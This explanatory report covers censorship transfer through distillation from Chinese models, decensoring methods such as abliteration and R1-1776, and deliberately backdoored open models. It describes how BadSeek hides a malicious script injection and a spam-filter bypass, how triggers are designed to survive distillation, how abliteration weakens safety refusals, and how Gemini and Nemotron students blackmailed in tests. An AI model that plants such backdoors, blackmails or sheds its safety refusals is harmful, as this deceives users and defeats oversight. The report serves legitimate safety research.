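CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The training data covered subjects such as option pricing and discounted cash flow and contained nothing about sensitive Chinese topics. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the experiment on the forum Hacker News, under the username cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*.

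To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 matched pairs of questions. One pair matches the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 scores from humans. Penligent reports the results as avoidance scores, where a higher score means a less complete or accurate answer.

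| Model | China-related questions | Comparison questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| gpt-oss-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| gpt-oss-120B trained with its own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120B trained with DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

Gorlla writes that every student stayed within 1 point of its base model, but the gap of the student that DeepSeek taught moved by 1.8 points. This discrepancy does not suggest inherited censorship, because the student's gap moved away from the teacher's. If the student had inherited even a tenth of the teacher's gap, its own would have risen by about 4.5 points.

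The news site Semafor reports that, when asked about Uyghur detention camps, V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence for them, while the student answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

The experiment is weak because the student learned so little from DeepSeek. When the student made a mistake in a finance problem, V4 Flash supplied a short hint at that point rather than a full answer, and the student continued in its own words. CTGT then trained the student on about the next 100 tokens. According to Penligent, the training set had 220 prompts and produced 176 examples of this kind, along with 181 completions for ordinary fine-tuning. At 100 tokens each, the 176 examples come to about 17,600 tokens, roughly the length of three or four of DeepSeek's own distillation samples.

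DeepSeek also seems to have been unnecessary as a teacher. Gorlla reports that gpt-oss-120B worked well as its own teacher, and CTGT released the self-taught version. If DeepSeek's hints added little that the student could not supply itself, they probably did not pass on much else, such as censorship.

Several readers on Hacker News objected that nobody should expect finance problems to transmit opinions about Tiananmen. One compared the experiment to training on forestry data. Gorlla replied that he had expected the result too, but that claims about the dangers of Chinese teacher models need data. This is a fair defense. The experiment tests whether censorship passes through unrelated material between models with different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues' results predict that it will not.

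CTGT has a commercial interest in whether censorship transfers. It distills models for regulated industries, and Gorlla told Semafor that these customers hesitate to use anything based on Chinese models, partly because inherited censorship could skew, for example, a description of risk in the Chinese property sector. The interest is indirect because the models CTGT sells do not use Chinese teachers. The company has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so others can check the result. Semafor notes that the study covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship did not transfer.

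This result is somewhat reassuring for a company that wants help with option pricing. It is much less informative for a developer who trains on complete answers to writing requests and factual questions, as DeepSeek did with its six student models.

### General questions answered by Qwen

The independent researcher's experiment comes closer to that situation. It used 20,000 prompts sampled from the data behind Olmo 3, an openly documented American model. They cover the wide range of requests that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Qwen3.5-9B answered all of them. The student was the pretrained version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had no chat training. The researcher chose it because the pretrained version of Qwen3.5-9B already censored a good deal, which would have made the result harder to interpret.

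He tested both models on the 90 questions that Casademunt and colleagues had set aside for their methods. Gemini 3 Flash checked each answer against the list of documented facts and counted how many the answer denied. The teacher's rate of false denials was about 44 percent. The student's was about 35 percent, even though Claude Haiku 4.5 had screened the student's training data and removed everything it considered sensitive in China.

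The researcher then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the 20,000, with answers from one of two teachers.

| Training data for Llama-3.2-3B | Documented facts falsely denied |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| 20,000 general prompts, answered by Qwen | about 35% |
| The same, plus 660 China prompts answered by Qwen | 48% |
| The same, plus 660 China prompts answered by Gemma-3-27B | about 5% |

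The 660 prompts make up only 3 percent of the data, but changing the source of their answers moved the rate from 48 to 5 percent. After the Taiwan experiment, a student is expected to copy the answers it sees about China. The 35 percent figure is surprising, but it also has the weakest control.

A pretrained model that has never been trained to answer questions is a poor baseline. It may ramble or continue the question, and then it denies few facts because it states few. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer like an assistant will get many details of Chinese history wrong, whichever teacher model it was trained on, so some of the 35 percent could be ordinary error. The proper control is the same Llama model trained on an honest teacher's answers to the same 20,000 prompts.

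The researcher ran a control of this kind in a parallel experiment on negative emotion, where he trained a Qwen model on answers from either Gemma or Llama. For censorship, he compares the result with honest baselines of about 5 percent. If one of these is a Llama student trained by an honest teacher without the 660 prompts, the objection is much weaker. The last row of the table does not resolve the objection, because that student was trained on honest answers about China.

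Another possible explanation is that the filter was too narrow. It targeted content sensitive in China, so a question about press freedom or the purpose of elections could pass. If Qwen answered such questions with an official slant, the student could have learned the slant and applied it to Tiananmen. Two researchers following up on the result suspect that more general political content is the cause, but their work is at an early stage.

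Casademunt and colleagues' small test with Alpaca also suggested that training on a Chinese teacher model's answers to general prompts can make a student model less truthful about China.

If DeepSeek's "general" samples had the same effect as these 20,000, its six students could have inherited many falsehoods despite their very low censorship rates in the audits, because Naseh and colleagues did not count factual errors as censorship.

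### Why deleting examples often fails

The idea for the experiment came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which reported in June 2026 that filtering often works surprisingly badly. The team studied three unwanted behaviors in its Gemini models. The models sometimes deny that the year is 2026, they express distress when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, and they resort to blackmail in a contrived test.

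To find the source of the behaviors, the team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data and varied only the answers. The student doubted the date and blackmailed when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It mostly did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The teacher's answers were therefore the main cause of these two behaviors, while distress depended more on the prompts.

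The team next traced the doubts about the date to 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date, and the blackmail to 540 prompts with role-play. Both habits disappeared when the team replaced Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's, but deleting the prompts changed almost nothing.

That difference matters to anyone who plans to delete political questions. After a deletion, the student has no examples of how to behave on the missing subject, so it has to extend what it learned from the rest of the teacher's answers. A replacement gives it examples of the better behavior. The experiment with 660 China prompts fits this account. After training on 20,000 examples with almost nothing on China, the student denied a third of the facts, and a small number of honest answers lowered that rate to about 5 percent.

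The independent researcher found the same pattern for blackmail when the teacher and student came from different companies. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in about 5 percent of runs before training on answers from Gemma-4-31B, and in 26 percent afterward. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26 percent, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with a Qwen model's lowered it to 8.7 percent. But a pretrained Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers almost never blackmailed, although Gemma did so nearly every time.

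Stricter filtering helped little. In the experiment on negative emotion, the researcher combined several passes of the filter, which removed about twice as many answers as a single pass. The student's average distress score fell from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Google DeepMind considers several explanations. The remaining data may contain mild versions of the habit that filters miss. The prompts may not determine how the student should behave, so it falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Or the student may infer what kind of assistant would write such answers and adopt the rest of its character. The team regards subliminal learning as unlikely because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. This is a good reason to doubt it, but two models from one company probably share much of their training data, which could make their associations unusually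 similar. The experiments with Gemma, Nemotron, Qwen and Llama do not have this problem.

### Claude's name without Claude's opinions

If students adopt a whole character, a student of Qwen might censor because it has come to resemble Qwen, which censors. Another 2026 experiment tested part of this idea, with the countries' roles reversed.

The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known models and removed every mention of a model or an AI company. They then trained a range of open models on the answers and asked them who they were. The pretrained OLMo-3-32B claimed to be Claude 52.8 percent of the time after training on answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.8 percent after training on human answers to the same questions.

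The effect came mostly from Claude's writing style. Recent pretraining data contain a lot of text by and about chatbots, so a model can associate that style with the name Claude. Using another model to rewrite Claude's answers in caveman English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three student models.

After the training, Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude 40.3 percent of the time. The researchers then asked it 20 sensitive questions about China, and its answers still followed the Chinese government's line far more often than Claude's did. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas Claude described the island's status as contested.

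So a student can take on its teacher's name without its political positions. The test is small, with one training run per model, and is better evidence about removing censorship than about acquiring it. Alibaba had already trained this Qwen model on how to answer such questions, and training on 1,000 everyday answers did not undo that. The pretrained Llama model had no such earlier training to overcome.

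The adopted-character explanation has another problem. When the independent researcher removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models from the negative-emotion data, the student stopped identifying as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. A student evidently doesn't need to identify as its teacher to copy the teacher's habits.

### Which experiment would decide

CTGT's experiment and the Qwen-to-Llama experiment differ in so many ways that both results can easily be correct.

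| | CTGT | Qwen to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | gpt-oss-120B, a finished chat model | Llama-3.2-3B, pretrained only |
| Prompts | 220, all on finance | 20,000 on general subjects |
| Teacher's contribution | Short hints | Complete answers |
| Part of the text used for training | Mainly about 100 tokens after each hint | The teacher's whole answer |
| Measure | Gap between matched questions | Share of documented facts denied |
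| Result | No sign of transfer | About 1% before, about 35% after |

The amount of data alone could account for the conflict. Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts of the same kind came to 18 million tokens, about a thousand times the roughly 17,600 in CTGT's hint-based training. The range of answers the prompts allow could matter as much. A finance problem has one right answer, and phantom transfer was weaker on prompts that left the teacher less freedom. The student's starting state also differed, since chat training had already given gpt-oss-120B a settled way of answering political questions.

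The measures could also give different results for the same student. If Llama-3.2-3B gets facts wrong about every country, its errors on the Holodomor would cancel those on the Great Leap Forward in CTGT's matched pairs, and the gap would be close to zero. The same student would look heavily censored on the list of Chinese facts. Running CTGT's published pairs on the Llama student would show how much of the 35 percent is specific to China, and it requires no further training.

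To find the cause of whatever remains, a researcher would have to train the same student on Qwen's answers and on an honest teacher's answers to identical prompts, once with general prompts and once with only mathematics and science prompts. *Imprinting* (October 2026) uses nearly this design to study a different trait, comparing teachers that accept harmful requests with teachers that avoid them. All the teachers answer the same 16,364 science and reasoning questions. The students train only on correct answers, and their training data contains no harmful requests or refusals.

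Three explanations for the false denials predict different results when one student learns from Qwen and another from an honest model. If the denials are a small model's errors, the two students will deny about equally many facts, whether the prompts are general or limited to mathematics and science. If the denials come from general political content, Qwen's student will do worse only with the general prompts. If every answer from Qwen carries some trace of its political training, Qwen's student will do worse even when trained only on mathematics and science. In that case, no choice of topics would make a censored teacher safe.

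Cost is hardly an obstacle, since the independent researcher spent about $30 on one training run with 20,000 of Gemma's answers. Repeating the comparison with gpt-oss-20B, the smaller version of CTGT's student, would also show whether earlier chat training protects a model. Olmo 3 itself is also worth testing, because its developers trained it on R1's and QwQ-32B's answers to the full set of prompts that Google DeepMind and the independent researcher both sampled from.

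## Tests of models after their censorship was removed

Replacing a teacher's political answers is one way to keep a student from inheriting censorship. Another is decensoring, which means retraining or editing a finished model so that it answers questions it used to evade. A developer can decensor the teacher before distillation or the student afterward.

Since early 2025, several companies have released decensored versions of DeepSeek and Qwen models, usually with their own test in which almost no censorship remained. Two independent research groups examined one of these models, Perplexity's R1-1776, and confirmed that it no longer refused. However, one group found that its answers were often worse than those the original R1 could produce, and the other found that refusals returned in a compressed copy.

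### R1-1776

The American AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776 in February 2025. According to eWeek's *Perplexity 1776 Model Fixes DeepSeek-R1's "Refusal to Respond to Sensitive Topics"*, experts working for the company identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor. Perplexity then collected prompts likely to trigger the censorship and trained R1 further to answer them openly. Naseh and colleagues report that there were 40,000 prompts, in several languages.

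One of Perplexity's examples is a question about how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 made no forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1-1776 wrote a financial analysis that mentioned possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks against American companies. Perplexity reported that the retraining had "no impact" on the model's core reasoning. According to Rager and colleagues, Perplexity also found no political censorship in the model's answers to a fixed set of test questions.

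Naseh and colleagues checked the claim about censorship by sending R1-1776 the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, using Perplexity's online service. R1-1776 censored none of them. The retraining removed R1's refusals and template answers on these prompts, all of which were in English.

That count ignores factual errors, so the researchers tested accuracy separately.

### Preferences between two answers

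Naseh and colleagues compared R1-1776's answers with the original R1's on 600 prompts from their list, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and the questions that GPT-4o had written. They induced the original R1 to reason first instead of giving a template answer. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, then picked the more factually accurate answer in each pair. GPT-4.1 also judged which answer was closer to that of another OpenAI model, o3-mini-high.

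| Judge | Question | R1-1776 preferred | R1 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Which answer is more accurate? | 41.83% | 58.17% |
| o3 | Which answer is more accurate? | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Which answer is closer to o3-mini-high's? | 30.17% | 69.83% |

These figures measure how often the judge preferred a model's answers, so the 42 percent in the first row is not R1-1776's accuracy rate. The judge had to choose one answer even when both were right or both were wrong, so a model that is nearly always correct could still lose most comparisons with one that is slightly better. The figures are also no reason to think that R1-1776 is less useful than R1 in its normal state, which would have answered almost all of these prompts with a template.

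Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the judges had no preference, a sample of 600 pairs would give a result between 46 and 54 percent about 95 times in 100. But the judges may have rewarded something other than accuracy, such as a more cautious tone. Machine-written questions also made up a third of the sample, compared with a tenth of the full list. Many of them ask about named individuals, and biographies are easy to get wrong.

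One such question was about Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident. R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, neither claim is true. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it. GPT-4.1 rated R1's answer as correct on these points.

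R1 therefore appears to have held the correct facts, and the retraining either failed to bring them out or made them harder to retrieve. A single pair of answers cannot establish this, because a model's answer changes from run to run. Both errors make Qin seem more prominent than he was. A model could make such errors if it had learned to praise dissidents in general without learning much about each one.

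Naseh and colleagues conclude more cautiously that further training "may negatively impact factuality". A better test would be to check both models' answers against a list of documented facts, as Casademunt and colleagues did for Qwen, rather than ask a judge which of two answers it prefers.

### Refusals that returned after compression

Perplexity also released a smaller R1-1776 with 70 billion parameters. Rager and colleagues describe it as a retrained version of DeepSeek's Llama-based student, so in this case Perplexity had decensored a student. They ran the same topic search that had found Chinese political subjects in the original student on two copies of this model, one with 16-bit weights and one with 8-bit weights. Developers store weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization, to make a model cheaper to run.

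The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics that the 16-bit copy answered, including Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system. When the researchers asked both copies to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy left its reasoning empty and gave R1's stock refusal, while the 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests and the crackdown. The two copies differed in both English and Chinese.

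This also affected people who used the model through Perplexity. Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship on the company's online service, and a Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the compressed model. The company had evaluated the uncompressed model during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

The paper's introduction describes "a substantial body of refusals" in the decensored model without mentioning compression. The detailed results support a narrower claim, because the search found no refusals on these topics in the 16-bit copy. This matches the zero reported in *R1dacted*, although Naseh and colleagues seem to have queried the full-size model. They were still consulting web sources on April 23, so they may have used Perplexity's service after the repair.

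Rager and colleagues do not establish why compression had this effect, but rounding is a possible explanation. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values. In a simple scheme, the software divides the largest weight in a group by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 0.127, the step is 0.001. If retraining moved one weight from 0.0301 to 0.0304, both values would round to 0.030 and the change would disappear. If it moved another weight from 0.0304 to 0.0306, the values would round to 0.030 and 0.031, making the change five times as large.

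Compression erases some of the retraining's changes to the weights and exaggerates others. Over millions of weights these errors roughly balance, so compression should add noise rather than simply undo the retraining. Cyberey and Evans found that DeepSeek's student models begin their reasoning or skip it depending on whether they write one line break or two. If the retraining left the model only slightly more likely to reason than to skip reasoning, the noise could make it skip the reasoning and refuse, as it did before the retraining. Comparing the probabilities of the single and double line-break tokens in the 16-bit and 8-bit copies would test this without new training.

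Whatever the mechanism, the retraining had not erased the old refusal. Many people run downloaded models in compressed form because the full version does not fit on their hardware. A developer who decensors a model but tests only the uncompressed weights could unknowingly distribute a model that is still censored when compressed.

### Abliteration

A developer can suppress a model's refusals by editing its weights instead of retraining it on new answers. This is called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration" according to the glossary *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* (2026).

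While a model processes text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. A direction is a pattern in those numbers. In many chat models, one direction is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak when it is about to answer. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce this pattern at full strength. The model is then unlikely to begin a reply with a refusal and usually attempts an answer.

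The edit affects whether the model answers but does not make the answer true. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen, when asked whether China has forced labor camps for Uyghurs, replied that there are none and mentioned "vocational skills education and training centers". Because Qwen did not refuse the question, suppressing refusals would probably not change this answer.

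Abliteration can increase the number of false statements a model makes, as it did in the Qwen model that Casademunt and colleagues edited. Assuming the edit did not affect the model's responses to questions it already answered, about three-quarters of its former refusals became answers with at least one false claim. A developer who distills from an abliterated Qwen could end up with more false denials in the training data than if they had used the original model, and false denials are harder to find than refusals.

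Safety training relies on the same pattern. The pattern appears when a model declines to help with a weapon, so an edit that weakens it also makes the model more willing to help. At the strongest setting, both teachers that Konig and colleagues altered gave unsafe answers to nearly all harmful requests.

A strong edit can also damage a model's other abilities. The YouTuber PewDiePie abliterated his own version of Qwen3.5-9B with an automatic tool called Heretic. In Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, he describes the aim as removing refusals without causing "brain damage" by removing too much. He says he drew the line at harm to oneself or others, but according to the article, the model's real limits are unclear.

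### Can an edit remove only the political refusals?

In 2025 Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, released DeepSeek R1 Slim, a smaller version of R1 from which it claims to have removed the censorship. Microsoft released its own retrained R1, MAI-DS-R1, the same year. In December Multiverse released an edited version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) states that the edit used no new training data, removed political refusals, kept the usual safety limits and did not change behavior on prompts that the original model did not censor.

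A selective edit may be possible. DeepSeek's Qwen-based students skipped their reasoning on most politically sensitive prompts but on few harmful ones, so political censorship in those models must depend partly on something other than general caution. An edit aimed at that difference could leave most safety refusals intact. But Qwen3-Next is a different model, and "identical behavior" is a very strong claim for any change to the weights. Multiverse published the code and questions it used to evaluate censorship and safety, so other researchers can repeat its tests. They should also try harmful requests outside its collection, which the company could not have used to adjust the edit.

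### Three decensored versions of Qwen

In the second half of 2026, companies turned to newer Qwen models. Each of them tested its own model, with these results.

| Company and model | Method | Test | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI, Qwen3.8-27B | "Targeted weight edit" | 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% censored | 3.5% censored |
| Nous Research, Arete-27B, made from Qwen3.8-27B | Further training | 803 prompts on seven groups of values | 22% with propaganda | 1% with propaganda |
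| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Further training to "unlearn" a behavior | 500 questions of its own | 46.6% with censorship, bias or propaganda | 4.0% with any of these |

Interpretic AI and Nous Research started from the same model, but Interpretic found censorship in 87 percent of the original model's answers, while Nous found propaganda in 22 percent. The questions probably account for most of the difference. Interpretic used the 113 politically sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set, which they based largely on events that Chinese censors suppressed. Nous asked about free speech, ideology, free markets, education, data protection, democracy and the environment. Some of these topics, such as recycling, are unlikely to prompt a Chinese model to repeat official language. The companies also counted different things, since a bare refusal counts as censorship but not as propaganda. Percentage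 drops on different tests are therefore not comparable.

Interpretic AI published its edited model on October 31, 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that another language model judged 98 of the original model's 113 answers to be censored, compared with 4 after the edit. The company did not name the judging model or say whether a person had checked any of its decisions. It also published no paper or code, and the term "targeted weight edit" could describe abliteration or something more selective.

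Interpretic used somebody else's questions, which reduces the risk of unintentionally fitting the test to its own model. Testing in Chinese was also sensible. SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the previous generation of Qwen in May 2025 and found the most thorough censorship in Chinese, some in English and less consistent censorship in Finnish. However, a model that no longer censors its answers in Chinese may still do so in English.

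The anoni.net community had found no independent replication by November 1, but that was only one day after the release, so the absence is weak evidence about whether the result will hold. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be incorrect, and its count does not show whether the 94 newly uncensored answers (98 minus 4) contain facts or official claims. The most useful next step would be to score the same answers for accuracy, as Pan and Xu did for the models in their study.

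### Restored facts or a different slant

A decensored model might recover facts that it had withheld, adopt the opposite political slant, or simply stop refusing. The best evidence that a model can recover facts comes from Casademunt and colleagues, who retrained a Qwen model on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The model then stated far more of the documented facts, which it must have known already.

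The results for Arete-27B are less clear. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors* reports that Nous used about 52.8 million tokens of training data, roughly 1 percent of what DeepSeek used for its six students. Nous concludes that the original model's bias was shallow and that training had applied it "late" and "thin". Propaganda nearly vanished after the retraining. But *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the model's factual accuracy score rose only from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5.

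Part of this could be due to the limited knowledge of a model with 27 billion parameters. Testing an American model of the same size on the same questions would show how much. If that model also scores about 3, Arete has recovered most of the knowledge expected of a model its size. If it scores 4 or more, many of Arete's new answers are free of Chinese propaganda but still wrong.

The small amount of training is also only weak evidence that the original bias was shallow, because a short round of training can instill strong censorship too, as the Taiwan experiment showed. The compressed R1-1776 suggests that a behavior can survive in the weights after training has hidden it. Nous makes a similar point about how easy such changes are, writing that the values of any open model are "only ever one fine-tune away", and this applies to Arete as well.

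Nous's stated goal for its modified Qwen was "to reinforce Western values", and Hirundo planned to call its own version "Westernized", according to CBS News. Nous does not claim to have made Qwen neutral. Retraining makes a model more accurate, whoever does it, if the model's answers now include the fact that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. But questions about free markets or education policy often have no documented factual answer, so replacing official Chinese views with American ones changes the model's slant.

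Naseh and colleagues tried to measure such a slant in R1-1776 by comparing it with o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. They therefore read the 30 percent figure as a sign that R1-1776 may still be biased. That interpretation depends heavily on the reference model. An answer can also be far from the reference because it is longer, more emphatic or wrong, and the biography of Qin Yongmin was both emphatic and wrong.

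A matched-pair test would better distinguish whether a decensored model has recovered facts or acquired a new slant. The model has a new slant if it criticizes China's treatment of protesters but makes excuses for comparable conduct by the United States, and it has probably recovered facts if it describes both accurately. CTGT's published pairs would be a convenient start.

### Decensoring the teacher or the student

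False denials may reach a student model even after a filter has removed political answers from the teacher's data. Making the teacher honest before distillation would reduce that risk throughout the data and for every student later trained on it.

Naseh and colleagues point out that most academic groups cannot afford to retrain a teacher of about 700 billion parameters to remove its censorship. Someone who uses a ready-made version such as R1-1776 avoids the cost but takes on that model's mistakes. For example, an invented biography contains no refusal or official phrase, so it would pass every filter designed to find Chinese censorship, and the student would learn to invent facts just as confidently.

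An abliterated teacher may also pass on its weakened safety refusals, even through harmless answers, as the altered teachers of Konig and colleagues did. Their students were copies of the same models as the teachers, so this is mainly a concern for a developer who distills an abliterated Qwen into another Qwen. That developer should test the student's safety refusals as well as its political answers.

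Cleaning the teacher also does nothing about censorship in the student's base model. Decensoring the student can address censorship from both the teacher and the base model at once, and the student is usually much smaller. The developer can also test the exact model that people will use. However, the developer has to repeat the work for each student, and perhaps after each further change. According to Tom's Hardware, PewDiePie planned two more days of reinforcement learning for his model, after which he would decensor it again, compress the weights and run his benchmarks. Testing after compression is the right order, given what happened to R1-1776.

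Abliteration is a poor way to correct a distilled student that makes false denials. Training the student on honest answers would work better, and the easiest time to add them is during distillation, as in the experiment with Gemma's answers about China.

This still requires a source of honest answers, and the developer's nationality is not a sufficient guide to finding one. Nous Research first planned to use Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company NVIDIA, to help retrain Qwen. According to the iXBT article, Nous found that Nemotron already leaned too far toward Chinese positions and switched to Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Nous does not know for certain why Nemotron had this slant, but possible causes include training on the answers of Chinese models and Chinese official text in the pretraining data. A developer who chose Nemotron because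 it was American, without testing it, would have tried to correct Qwen's Chinese official views with a model that also leaned toward them.

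## Open models backdoored on purpose as demonstrations

A backdoor is much harder to find than censorship. Anyone can check whether a model censors Tiananmen by asking about it, but a backdoor appears only in response to its trigger, which may be known only to the person who planted it. Since early 2025, several people have backdoored open models to test how well the behavior stays hidden and whether it survives when someone reuses the model. They found that an ordinary backdoor rarely reaches a distilled student, but that an attacker who plans for distillation can pass one on much more reliably.

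### BadSeek

In February 2025, Shrivu Shankar published BadSeek, a modified copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model for writing code. He describes it in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025). When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a malicious script tag for a domain that Shankar owns. When it screens email for fraud, it classifies every message from that domain as safe.

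A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Shankar changed weights only in the first layer. Given an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), the changed layer produces roughly the numbers the original would have produced if the prompt had also included instructions for the backdoor. The later layers are unchanged from Alibaba's model, so the model follows instructions that aren't in the prompt. The training took 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

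Shankar calls BadSeek "nearly identical" to the original. That is plausible, since most of the weights are unchanged and the model runs on the same software, but he gives no benchmark results. BadSeek's Hugging Face page is titled *Backdoored Model*, so the demonstration doesn't test how long an unsuspecting user would take to notice the backdoor.

Reading the weights did not reveal the backdoor. Shankar plotted the differences between a normal model and a backdoored one, and the plot shows which numbers changed but not what the changes do. No tool translates weights back into readable instructions. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025) objected to the term "open source" because published weights are more like a program's machine code than its source code.

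Comparing weights helps when someone claims to be sharing an exact copy of Alibaba's model, because any difference disproves the claim. It helps much less with a derivative model, whose weights are supposed to differ. The publisher can attribute the changes to a small improvement or to rounding during compression. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare against.

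Shankar doubts the other obvious defenses too. Reviewing the code a model writes may come too late, because developers often run code before anyone reviews it. Reviewers could also miss a backdoor as small as a one-letter typo in a package name. Testing many prompts would miss a backdoor that responds only to one system prompt. Asking BadSeek for its instructions does expose the extra one, but Shankar thinks more training could easily prevent this. He also claims a reasoning model could reason innocently and still write malicious code. He reports no test of either claim.

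BadSeek shows that one person with modest hardware can hide harmful behavior in a popular open model. It is not evidence that any company has done so, and Shankar writes that nobody knows whether models such as R1 contain backdoors. To establish that someone tampered with a released model, investigators would have to find the hidden behavior in that model and rule out that it arose by accident during training.

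### Why a rare trigger may not reach the student

If none of the distillation prompts contains the trigger, the teacher answers normally and the student has no planted behavior to copy.

Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt per million. A data set of 800,000 samples, about the size DeepSeek used for its six students, would contain 0.8 triggered examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is e^−0.8, or about 45 percent. One example is very unlikely to be enough to teach the student the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues planted documents in pretraining data, 100 were too few and 250 were enough, though distillation may require a different number. For 800,000 samples to contain 250 triggered examples on average, the trigger would have to appear in one prompt out of 3,200.

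Censorship does not have this problem because its triggers are common topics. If one prompt in 10,000 touched on Taiwan, Xi Jinping or another sensitive subject, the same data set would contain about 80 such prompts by chance. That is more than the 30 censored answers that were enough in the Taiwan experiment, although that student saw far less clean data.

BadSeek's trigger is common, since many programming prompts ask for a web page. A student trained on its answers would probably learn to add the malicious script, but the developer could find the script by searching the training data for unfamiliar domains. A rare trigger hides the backdoor from the developer but also keeps the student from learning it, a trade-off that an attacker faces and a censor does not.

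De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this with six backdoored versions of Llama 2, each meant to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. The researchers distilled each version into a clean Llama 2 model by training it on the backdoored model's output probabilities for the Alpaca instructions. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

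| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several tokens together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A particular topic, such as OpenAI | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| "SUDO" at the end of the prompt | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

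No student exceeded 6 percent. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The last row is the most convincing, because that teacher gave harmful answers almost every time it saw the trigger and its student almost never did. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the scarcity of the trigger words, which they found in at most about 1 percent of Alpaca's instructions.

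### Triggers built from common words

De Muri and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive distillation. Its trigger is three words that are each common in the prompts a developer is likely to use but rarely occur together. The teacher's answers look normal because the full trigger almost never comes up. But each word on its own slightly raises the probability of the planted behavior, and a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities learns the link between the words and the behavior.

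The clearest results come from a harmless version in which the trigger makes the model answer in French.

| Teacher and student | Student answers in French, with trigger | Student answers in French, without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The last row matters most for the wider question of inheritance because its backdoor passed from Meta's model to one from the French company Mistral. Subliminal learning, by contrast, mostly requires a teacher and student with the same starting weights.

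For harmful requests, only the Llama 2 student had a backdoor that clearly depended on the trigger. It answered 25 percent of these requests with the trigger and 5 percent without it. The Qwen student answered 63 percent with the trigger but also 45 percent without it, and the Mistral student answered about 21 percent either way. Distillation seems to have weakened the safety training of these two students in general, which a developer could discover with an ordinary safety test.

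To test whether word frequency was responsible, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the three trigger words, then put them back gradually. The more of these instructions the student trained on, the stronger its backdoor became. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word. This is good evidence for the frequency explanation, because the teacher stayed the same and only the prompts changed.

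The attacker has to guess which prompts the developer will use. It helps that many developers use the same few public collections, and that triggers chosen for Alpaca often worked on other data sets. Triggers chosen for a mathematics collection did not transfer well to other subjects.

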